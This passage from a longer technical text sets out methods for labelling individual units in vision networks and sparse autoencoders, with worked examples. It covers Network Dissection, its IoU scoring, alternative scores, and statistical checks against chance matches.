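Even the corrected result provides little evidence about learned filters. Leutenegger included a simple model with no network, made up of one map of brightness and one of local contrast. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with each map averaged over a 4×4 grid, this model's predictions correlated with V1 responses at 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

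## Matching a filter to a labelled concept

We cannot learn what a filter detects by comparing its layer's weights with random ones. To find out whether a unit detects lamps, we have to compare its feature maps with pictures in which someone has marked the lamps. Network Dissection makes this comparison for every unit in a layer and more than a thousand concepts, and many later labelling methods extend it or try to correct its flaws.

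### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of annotated pictures into one called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual pixels, while those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. A program assigned a colour label to every pixel. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

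The average scene label in Broden has 38 images, while the average colour label has 59,250. Broden also has no label for some of the concepts that units detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. A unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools would overlap poorly with "chair" and might get no label.

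### Scoring a unit

The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit's response exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotated image, interpolating between neighbouring values, and keep the pixels where the result is at least T. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
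4. For each concept, with labelled region L, compute IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where the bars count pixels and both sums run over the images.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The threshold T is strict. A feature map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, and on average less than one per image exceeds T. Because T comes from the unit's own responses, every unit's mask has about the same total size, even if the unit has learned nothing.

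To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector. Ten lamp detectors therefore count once.

### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a concept covers 2% of all pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%. If the mask lies entirely inside the concept, the intersection is 0.5% and the union is 2%, so the IoU is 0.25, the maximum for a mask this size. If the unit is unrelated to the concept, about 2% of its mask will fall on the concept by chance. The intersection is then 0.01% and the union is 2.49%, so the IoU is about 0.004. The cut-off of 0.04 is about ten times what an unrelated unit would get, but less than a sixth of the maximum.

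For a concept that covers a share p of the pixels, with p at least 0.5%, the highest possible IoU is 0.005/p. This maximum falls to 0.04 when p is 12.5%, so a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels could not pass, however closely the unit followed it. Raw scores are also hard to compare across concepts because the maximum depends on p. An IoU of 0.05 is nearly perfect for a concept that covers 9% of the pixels but poor for one that covers 1%.

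A unit can also pass while responding mostly to something else. If a fraction f of its mask lies on the 2% concept, the IoU is 0.5f / (2.5 − 0.5f), which exceeds the 0.04 threshold once f is above 0.19. So a unit could be labelled "lamp" even if four-fifths of its strongest responses were to other things.

Unlike this idealised case, the real method sums only over images that have labels of the same category as the concept, so a texture's score depends only on images with texture labels. A unit that responds to textures may exceed its threshold at 2% of the positions in those images instead of 0.5%, which raises the maximum IoU. Colour labels cover every image, so the 12.5% limit applies to colours almost exactly. Eleven colours share all the pixels, so each covers 9.1% on average, and a colour with that coverage has a maximum IoU of only 0.055.

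The label can also change with the threshold. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it from 0.5% towards 4%, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. One unit selective for paintings and another selective for horses both received the label "brown". This is partly because the maximum possible IoU changes with the threshold, and at 4% an average colour could reach 0.44. But the two units did respond to brown things in general, and showed a preference for paintings or horses only in their strongest responses.

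### Human ratings

To test the labels, Bau and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units. The network was an AlexNet trained to classify places:

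| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Approval of human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The percentages apply only to the units in the first row. In the last layer, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or just over half of the layer.

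Approval also depended on the kind of concept. In the last layer, Zhou and colleagues report 75% approval for object labels but only 39% for texture labels. Human descriptions of the texture units had 96% approval, so these units did have a recognisable pattern, but the automatic label was usually the wrong name for it. Automatic object labels such as "bus" are therefore more reliable than texture labels such as "chequered".

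### Untrained and rotated layers

Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet with random weights and also followed an AlexNet through training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training pictures. If the method gave object and part labels to random filters just as readily, it would have found these detectors from the start.

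The labels also varied with the training task in a sensible way. For example, a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures, which never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors.

The random rotation described earlier is a stricter baseline than an untrained network, because it preserves everything the layer has learned. Bau and colleagues used it to test whether training aligns concepts with individual units. The usual assumption at the time was that most directions in a layer's response space correspond to some concept, so a random mixture of units should be as easy to name as a single unit. The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%, which fits alignment with individual units and not the usual assumption.

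The IoU formula shows why mixing concepts in one map lowers its scores so much. Suppose a map's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, and the map responds equally to k concepts that don't overlap, each covering 2%. Each concept gets 1/k of the mask, so its IoU is (0.5/k) / (2.5 − 0.5/k). This is 0.25 for one concept, 0.11 for two and 0.042 for five. With six it is 0.034, and the map no longer counts as a detector for any of them. A random rotation usually gives every new map some weight on all 256 old ones.

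Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on places and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also froze the convolutional layers of a place classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original maps and 51.7% with rotated ones, so rotation had kept the information in a form that the new layers could learn to use about as well.

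A few of the random mixtures still looked meaningful. One responded to heads, and the image patches that activated it most seemed highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole image set was lower than the best single unit's.

The rotation experiment justifies examining units one at a time, at least as a first step, but it doesn't show that units are the best directions to examine. Training also affects how closely concepts align with units. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's responses during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation as it trains.

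### Filters that match no object part

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari came to a less favourable conclusion. They searched an AlexNet trained to detect objects for filters that respond to parts such as wheels, legs and heads.

Their first test used 105 parts that people had outlined. They treated every peak in a feature map as a detection, adjusted its position and shape with a fitted correction, and counted it as right if it overlapped a real part with an IoU of at least 0.4. They then gave each part an average precision, a score that is higher when more instances are found with fewer false alarms. The test was generous because they used pictures from the network's own training set, cropped to the object, and searched for the best combination of filters. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had an average precision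 above 30%.

The best combinations found more than half of the instances for 71 of the parts. Many filters therefore responded to a part, but they also responded to so much else that they were poor detectors of it.

In the second test, two annotators assessed the 256 filters of the last convolutional layer for each of 16 object classes. For each filter and class, they looked at the ten images of that class that activated the filter most and judged whether the active regions covered the same thing in at least seven. On average across the classes, 7% of the filters matched a part of the object, 3% matched background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, often a colour or texture. About 78% matched nothing the annotators could identify.

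This result can be reconciled with the human ratings for Network Dissection, where 194 of 256 units had a valid description, because the two studies tested different things. The raters saw the patches that activated a unit most across all images, while the annotators had to find a pattern within each class. A filter that detects dog heads may well match nothing on buses, and it then counts among the 78% for that class. The 78% is therefore not the share of filters that are meaningless, but it does show that a label based on a filter's strongest responses is a poor guide to its behaviour on most kinds of object.

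The filters that most affected the network's output were easier to name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one filter at a time and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. On average, only nine filters per class had a clear effect. Of these, 40% matched a part and 18% matched nothing identifiable. The average class score was 69.2. Switching off these nine or so filters together lowered it by 48.6, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8. The network's decisions are therefore easier to explain than one would expect from the 7%.

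### Concepts spread over many filters

Network Dissection looks for the best concept for each unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from the concept and asked how many filters it takes to represent it. For each concept, they fitted one weight per filter and predicted its region as

M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]).

Here Aₖ is the feature map of filter k, Tₖ is its 0.5% threshold, and the square bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a position belongs to the predicted region if that value is above 0.5. Putting all the weight on one filter gives a single-filter detector again.

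Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one set of images and scored them on another. They also chose the best single filter on one set and scored it on the other, whereas Network Dissection chooses a label and reports its score on the same images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of 682 concepts. The share rose to 88.1% when the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or objects that covered less than 1% of the image, for which the fit was unreliable.

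Performance at predicting regions peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Colours may need the most, even though "red" seems simpler than "dog", because an object classifier has little need for a separate red unit in its last layer.

Most filters also contributed to several concepts. Some sharing is inevitable, because 682 concepts divided among 256 filters comes to 2.7 each. But the sharing was uneven. In the first layer, where the average was 10.7 concepts per filter, around 15% of the filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts. In most layers, a substantial share of the filters were not the best choice for any concept. These counts probably overstate the sharing, because a search for the best filter returns one even when no filter matches the concept well.

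Single filters also missed their concept in many images. The best filter for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs, often because no position exceeded the threshold. This is partly a consequence of the method, since on average fewer than one position per image exceeds the threshold. The overall IoU doesn't reflect these failures because it adds up the pixels from all images before dividing.

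Single-filter scores still have some value. For 82% of the concepts in the last layer, filters with a higher IoU of their own also tended to get more weight in the combination. With 256 adjustable weights, a fitted combination can show that a layer contains information about dogs, but not that the network ever combines its filters in that way. Together with the rotation experiment, these results suggest that a single filter is a better guide to a concept than a random direction, but usually a worse one than a fitted direction.

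### Polysemantic units

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Labelling this polysemantic filter "wheel" would correctly describe its response to cars but not to cats.

The three responses may have a common cause. Wheels, legs and paws are all found at the bottom of the object, where it meets the ground, and the filter may detect some pattern there that has no everyday name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also raise the possibility of a shared stimulus that people are not aware of. If there is one, the filter detects a single feature that the vocabulary has no word for. Alternatively, the network may use one unit for unrelated features, as it might under superposition. The top images alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. It would help to show the filter the suspected common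 pattern by itself, such as a dark shape under a plain box.

Some units look polysemantic only because the labels are too narrow. Fong and Vedaldi describe a filter that responds to sheep, cows and horses, and suggest that it detects farm animal torsos. Bau and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. This may be a similar case, since a jet's fuselage is often a white ellipsoid.

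Retraining a network can show that a filter's label is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, retrained it on places and compared the labels of the units in its last convolutional layer before and after. The labels of 117 of the 256 units changed. In 96 of these, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, which suggests that "dog" had described only part of what the unit responded to.

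Network Dissection can easily miss a polysemantic unit because it keeps only the top label. If a unit responds equally to lamps and fountains, each covering 2% of the pixels, its IoU is 0.11 for both, nearly three times the cut-off, but the method lists it as a detector of only one. Reporting the second and third labels with their scores is an easy precaution.

### Labels from image-text models

Network Dissection is limited to concepts that someone has already labelled and outlined in Broden's images. Newer methods avoid this limit by using models trained on both images and text. The best known of these models, CLIP, turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a phrase that describes it. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare the images that strongly activate a unit with a long list of candidate words, so no one has to draw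 outlines. SemanticLens averages the embeddings of a unit's top images and picks the phrase with the closest embedding. MILAN needs no word list, because it writes a description of the top images using a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units.

Most of these methods match words to whole images and lose some of the information about location that outlines provide. If the top images show cats sitting in cartons, the label may be "cat" even though the unit responds to the carton. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this with contrasting images. For each top image, they find the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, to which the unit responds less than its average. They then remove what the two images share:

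v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻),

where x⁺ is the top image, x⁻ the contrasting one, φ the embedding (scaled to length 1) and ⟨ , ⟩ the dot product. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The method adds up the results for all top images, weighted by the unit's response, and chooses the label whose embedding fits the total best.

In a two-dimensional example, the first number stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". An image of a cat in a carton has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so on its own it would get the label "cat". The contrasting image shows a cat without a carton and has the embedding (0, 1). The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.8. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), so the label changes to "carton".

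Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures of each one and measuring the unit's average response as a share of its maximum. For 200 units of a ResNet-50, using the same list of candidate words, the averages were 28.2% for SemanticLens, 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 34.4% for the contrastive method. In a ResNet-101 they were 35.3%, 36.2% and 37.1%, a small gain given standard errors of about two points. The label of one ResNet-50 unit changed from "resort area" to "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts.

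The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a unit that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared with the elephant images removed most of the animal content, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "African elephant". This unit came from a transformer, but the problem can arise in any network when the contrasting images are too similar to the top ones. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the two groups of images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves the vector with only √(1 − 0.96²), or 28%, of its original length.

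Even a long list of candidates may lack the right word. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for it. The search starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that excite the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model receives the labels tried so far with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator then draws five pictures of the new label, and the unit's average response to them becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader term that covers the three best labels. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of units received a final label that wasn't among the class names.

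The search selects for high responses to generated pictures, so a test that also uses generated pictures will favour it. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well each label predicted the unit's responses to real images. Their method came first overall, but on two ResNets trained on places it came second to Describe-and-Dissect, which has a language model summarise descriptions of image crops. They also edited the named object out of some photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's response to almost nothing, which is better evidence for a label than a high score. Other edits failed or left artefacts, which made the results hard to interpret.

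Polysemantic units are still a problem for this kind of search, because once it finds a promising label, it tends to try variations of that label and may never reach the unit's other concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use labels that can combine several concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They still use IoU, which preserves information about location, but a segmentation model draws the outlines for any concepts the user lists. They also split a unit's responses into five ranges from weak to strong and label each range separately, instead of relying only on the top 0.5%.

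The automatic outlines worked about as well as human ones. For 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on places, the average IoU in the strongest range was 0.079 with automatic outlines and 0.070 with human ones. In the weakest range, the figures were 0.212 and 0.219. These more flexible labels require a much larger search. A list of 1,197 concepts contains about 285 million different sets of three, even before choosing between AND, OR and NOT. With so many candidates, some will fit a unit well by chance.

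## Choosing a score and ruling out chance matches

A label can match a unit by chance, and the risk grows with the number of labels tried. Before testing for chance matches, an investigator should check that the score can detect a wrong label, because several popular scores give the maximum value to labels that are far too broad or too narrow.

### Scores as functions of two lists

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all published tests of a label have the same form. One list of numbers, a, holds the unit's response to each test image. A second list, c, records whether each image contains the concept, either as 1 or 0 or as the share of raters who see it. The score is a function of the two lists, s(a, c). The lists can also have one entry per pixel instead of one per image, as in Network Dissection.

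Many scores first use a threshold to turn the responses into 1s and 0s. If A is the set of images that activate the unit and C is the set that contain the concept, three common scores are

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|,
precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|,
IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so their recall is the share of the unit's active images that the label covers. Readers who think of the unit as a detector for the concept would swap the first two names.

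Their example has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so the correct label is "pet":

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot separate it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right label.

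Asking raters whether a label fits a unit's top images measures only recall. The human ratings of Network Dissection's labels used this method, so they could reveal a label that was wrong or too narrow, but not one that was too broad. For example, raters would have approved "animal" for a unit whose top images showed dogs and cats.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two errors in the example into general tests of a score. Both tests start from a unit whose correct label is known. The missing-labels test deletes each positive entry in c with probability one half, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to randomly chosen other images until about twice as many images have it, which makes the label too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

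They scaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units, both in simulations of perfect units and in real vision and language models. Of the 18 scores, five passed, two were borderline and eleven failed:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed | correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
| Borderline | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |
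| Favoured labels that were too narrow | precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Favoured labels that were too broad | recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed in both directions | accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation, Spearman correlation on top-and-random samples |

F1 combines precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The inverse scores swap the roles of unit and concept. WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) passed only with some settings.

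Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images contain a concept and a perfect unit is active on exactly those 10. All the scores start at 1. Now suppose the label also covers 10 more images, so that half of the images it marks are wrong. Accuracy falls only to 0.999, because the label and the unit still agree on the 9,980 images where the label is absent and the unit is inactive. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on images where the unit is active and images where it is inactive, falls to 0.9995. IoU leaves out those 9,980 images and falls to 0.5, while F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71.

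Mean activation difference is the unit's average response with the concept minus its average response without it. This score has the opposite problem. If the unit's response is 1 on the 10 images and 0 elsewhere, deleting half of the labels only lowers the difference from 1 to 0.9995.

The choice of images matters as much as the formula. To save effort, some researchers compute a correlation on a sample of half top images and half random ones. Correlation then fails the extra-labels test, because the sample contains very few of the inactive images that would show that a label is too broad.

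Generated pictures cause the reverse problem. A picture drawn for "thatch palm" also shows a palm tree, leaves and probably sky, but the test records only the prompt. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests are limited to scores that favour narrow labels. This weakens the comparisons described earlier that used average responses to generated pictures to judge labelling methods. If a unit responds to all palms, its average response to pictures of thatch palms cannot show that the label "thatch palm" is too narrow.

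In a second comparison, they used units with a known function, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for a class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU and F1 at 0.81. Precision failed the missing-labels test but reached 0.80 here, nearly as high as IoU, while recall reached only 0.67. A drawback of cosine similarity is that it is very sensitive to a unit's average response.

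Correlation is therefore a good default for whole images, and IoU for outlined regions. Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement, because a unit that detects beds may still correlate well with "lamp" in photographs of bedrooms.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Testing 256 units against Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts takes 306,432 comparisons. If each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, we should expect about 306 false matches even in a layer where no unit means anything. If the comparisons are independent, each unit has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹¹⁹⁷) of at least one false match, so about 179 of the 256 units would get a label.

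The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false match in the layer below 5%, each pair must have a p-value below 0.05/306,432, or about 0.00000016. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real association.)

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applied such a correction to TabPFN, a model for tables of data, with medical diagnoses as the concepts. It took the best pair of unit and diagnosis from each of four prediction tasks, and only two of the four pairs remained significant. In one of the pairs that didn't, the unit was more strongly associated with transport accidents than any of the other 2,303 units. Taken alone, that rank has a p-value of 1/2,304, or 0.0004, but some unit always has to rank first, and the corrected p-value was 1.

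Bonferroni is strict and will reject many real matches. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p_k ≤ kα/m,

and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. Suppose five tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.2. With α = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts four results. Bonferroni compares all five with 0.01 and accepts one. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which uses the procedure to compare groups of units with random groups, notes that it relies on the tests being independent. Tests of "bed", "pillow" and "bedroom" on the same unit are not.

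### Shuffled labels

A permutation test avoids the assumption of independence by measuring what chance produces in the actual data. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) gives the general steps, which for one unit become:

1. Compute the unit's IoU with every concept and note the highest.
2. Shuffle the annotations among the images, so that each feature map is paired with the labels of a different picture.
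3. Recompute every IoU and again note the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles, b, whose highest IoU is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

If four of the 999 shuffles do as well as the real labels, the p-value is 0.005. Because every shuffle repeats the search for the best concept, this p-value already accounts for trying 1,197 concepts. To account for all 256 units as well, we can record the highest IoU in the whole layer for each shuffle. Testing each unit-concept pair separately with a Bonferroni correction would need more than six million shuffles, because 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

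Researchers who map brain injuries to symptoms also use the shuffled maximum. *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016) compared it with controlling the false discovery rate, as Benjamini-Hochberg does. False discovery rate control estimated the share of false positives accurately with 124 patients and a very strong simulated effect, but consistently underestimated it with 62 or 31 patients. Many of Network Dissection's concepts have similarly few examples, so the shuffled maximum is probably safer for them.

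The shuffle should swap whole annotation maps between images rather than scatter the labels of single pixels. Neighbouring pixels are alike, so scattering their labels would make the baseline far too easy to beat. Swapping whole maps also keeps labels in their typical positions. A unit that responds near the top of every picture will therefore overlap with "sky" both before and after the shuffle, and will not pass the test as a sky detector.

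### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT language model with random weights. Some patterns in the model's responses to 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

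Correcting for the number of tests removes that result, but it doesn't help if the association is real and has nothing to do with learning. An untrained filter whose weights happen to be mostly positive responds to bright patches, so it will overlap with "snow" more than expected by chance. Shuffling the annotations destroys this overlap, so the filter passes the permutation test. Only a comparison with untrained networks will show that training wasn't needed.

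The two baselines test different things, and a mapping should beat both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting a single block of the network, applying a random rotation (as Bau and colleagues did) or using a partly trained copy. Another option is a network trained on random labels.

### New images

The score used to select a label is too high on average, even if the label is right. Suppose a unit is unrelated to all 1,197 concepts and its scores vary randomly around zero. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be about 3.3 standard deviations above zero, but the expected score for the same label on new images is zero.

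For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing labels on images that weren't used to find them. This also reduces the number of comparisons. If we use half the images to choose a label for each unit and the other half to test it, the second half involves only 256 tests. At a fluke rate of one in a thousand, we should expect 0.26 false matches instead of 306.

Another check is whether a unit's label stays the same when the images are resampled. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a bootstrap, which draws a new set of images from the original one with repeats allowed and finds the label again. After many rounds, the investigator reports the set of most frequent labels rather than a single label. The method gives a bound on the probability that this set includes the right label, provided that the right label is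 among the candidates and the score can distinguish it from the others. If a unit's label alternates between "bed" and "pillow", reporting both is more accurate than reporting either one. But a stable label can still be wrong, as when a bed unit gets the label "lamp" in every round.

### A worked case: concept induction

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) tested labels on new images. They fine-tuned InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on ten kinds of scene and examined 64 units in a dense layer near the output. Unlike convolutional filters, which produce feature maps, these units each give one number per image.

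For each unit, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum response and those that produced at most 20%. Concept induction then searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for a description that covered the first group and excluded the second. To test each description, they downloaded up to 100 pictures from Google Images. They confirmed a label if the unit fired on at least 80% of the pictures in a first batch. They then used the remaining fifth of the pictures to test statistically whether the unit responded more strongly to pictures found with its own label than to those found with other labels.

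Of the 64 units, 32 had their labels confirmed, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test at p < 0.05. These p-values are not corrected for the 32 tests. A Bonferroni correction would leave 26 units significant, and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction would leave all 29, so chance cannot explain most of the results.

How selective the units are is a different matter. The "crosswalk" unit fired on 81% of crosswalk pictures and on 23% of the others. None of the other 31 units had a lower rate on other pictures. The "fence" unit fired on 99% of fence pictures but also on 78% of the others. Across the confirmed units, the average rate on other pictures was about 53%. (*A Case Study on Concept Induction* is not unusual here: in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), which introduced the procedure, a unit labelled "crosswalk" fired on 29% of other pictures.)

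Selectivity matters most when the concept is rare. If one picture in 30 shows a crosswalk, only about 11% of the pictures that activate the crosswalk unit will contain one. A unit that fires on nearly everything can also easily meet the 80% requirement. Even a unit that fired on 78% of all pictures, whatever they showed, would reach 80% in a batch of 80 about two times in five.

The figures are less damaging than they look because "firing" appears to mean any response above zero. That would explain why the median response to other pictures is zero for exactly those units that fire on fewer than half of them. Strong responses were more selective. The crosswalk unit's median response was 3.20 to crosswalks and zero to other pictures, while the fence unit's was 3.07 to fences and 1.61 to other pictures.

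In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, the rule for confirming a label measures only precision, which favours narrow labels. The statistical test, a Mann-Whitney U test, ranks the pictures by response. It is equivalent to what they call inverse AUC and has the same bias. Neither can show that a label covers only a small part of what a unit responds to. Correlation or F1, computed from the same pictures, would have been a better test.

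### Real and generated images

In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) retrained the network and repeated the procedure. They confirmed 25 units, down from 32, and 24 of the 25 passed the statistical test. The difference gives some idea of how much such counts vary between training runs.

They then compared the units' responses to 793 real photographs and to generated versions with the same kind of scene and the same objects. On average, 42 of the 64 units responded less strongly to images generated from a text description, and 53 responded less strongly to images generated from the real photograph. Among units whose label matched an object in the photograph, the real image produced the stronger response in 66% of comparisons with the text-based images and 74% of comparisons with the photograph-based ones. Mild JPEG compression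 of the real photographs did not have this effect, so a slight loss of quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the larger differences come from how the researchers selected the units. One test kept only units whose response to the real image was at least 80% of their maximum, then counted how many also reached that level for the generated image. Because only those units were counted, the generated image's count could equal the real image's but never exceed it. Another test compared responses only in units that had responded strongly to the real photograph, which also favours the real photograph. Both tests also gave positive results for mild JPEG compression.

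The fairer comparisons still matter when testing labels with generated pictures, because a weak response to a generated lamp may mean either that the label is wrong or that the picture lacks something the unit responds to. Including real photographs of lamps helps to distinguish the two explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on a layer's responses to split them into a larger number of candidate features. The hope is that each feature will be monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one concept, even where the layer's own units are polysemantic. For a convolutional layer, let x be the list of responses of all units at one position. The SAE computes

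z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z holds the strengths of the candidate features, x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x, and f sets most of z to zero. The first half, the encoder, determines when each feature is active. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the layer's units. Applied at every position, the encoder is a 1×1 convolution followed by a nonlinearity. The standard training objective is to minimise

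‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

so the SAE has to rebuild x accurately while keeping the total strength of its features low.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The response (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ. It is also twice the third direction, with a penalty of 2λ. The objective is therefore lower for the single feature than for the mixture of two.

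An SAE makes chance matches a much bigger problem. With 32 features per unit, a common ratio in language models, a layer of 256 units yields 8,192 candidates. Comparing them with 1,197 concepts takes 9.8 million comparisons. If one in a thousand comparisons produces a match by chance, there will be about 9,800 false matches.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built baselines by keeping part of an SAE random while training the rest. The first freezes the decoder, so its features keep random directions. The second freezes the encoder, so the patterns that trigger its features stay random. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move from its random start only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8.

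They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each. The partly random versions scored nearly as well:

| | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

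The second column combines results from different autoencoders. The frozen decoder, for example, did best at finding concepts, and the soft-frozen decoder did best at rebuilding and editing. Across several layers and two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than these autoencoders in all 30 comparisons of rebuilding, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

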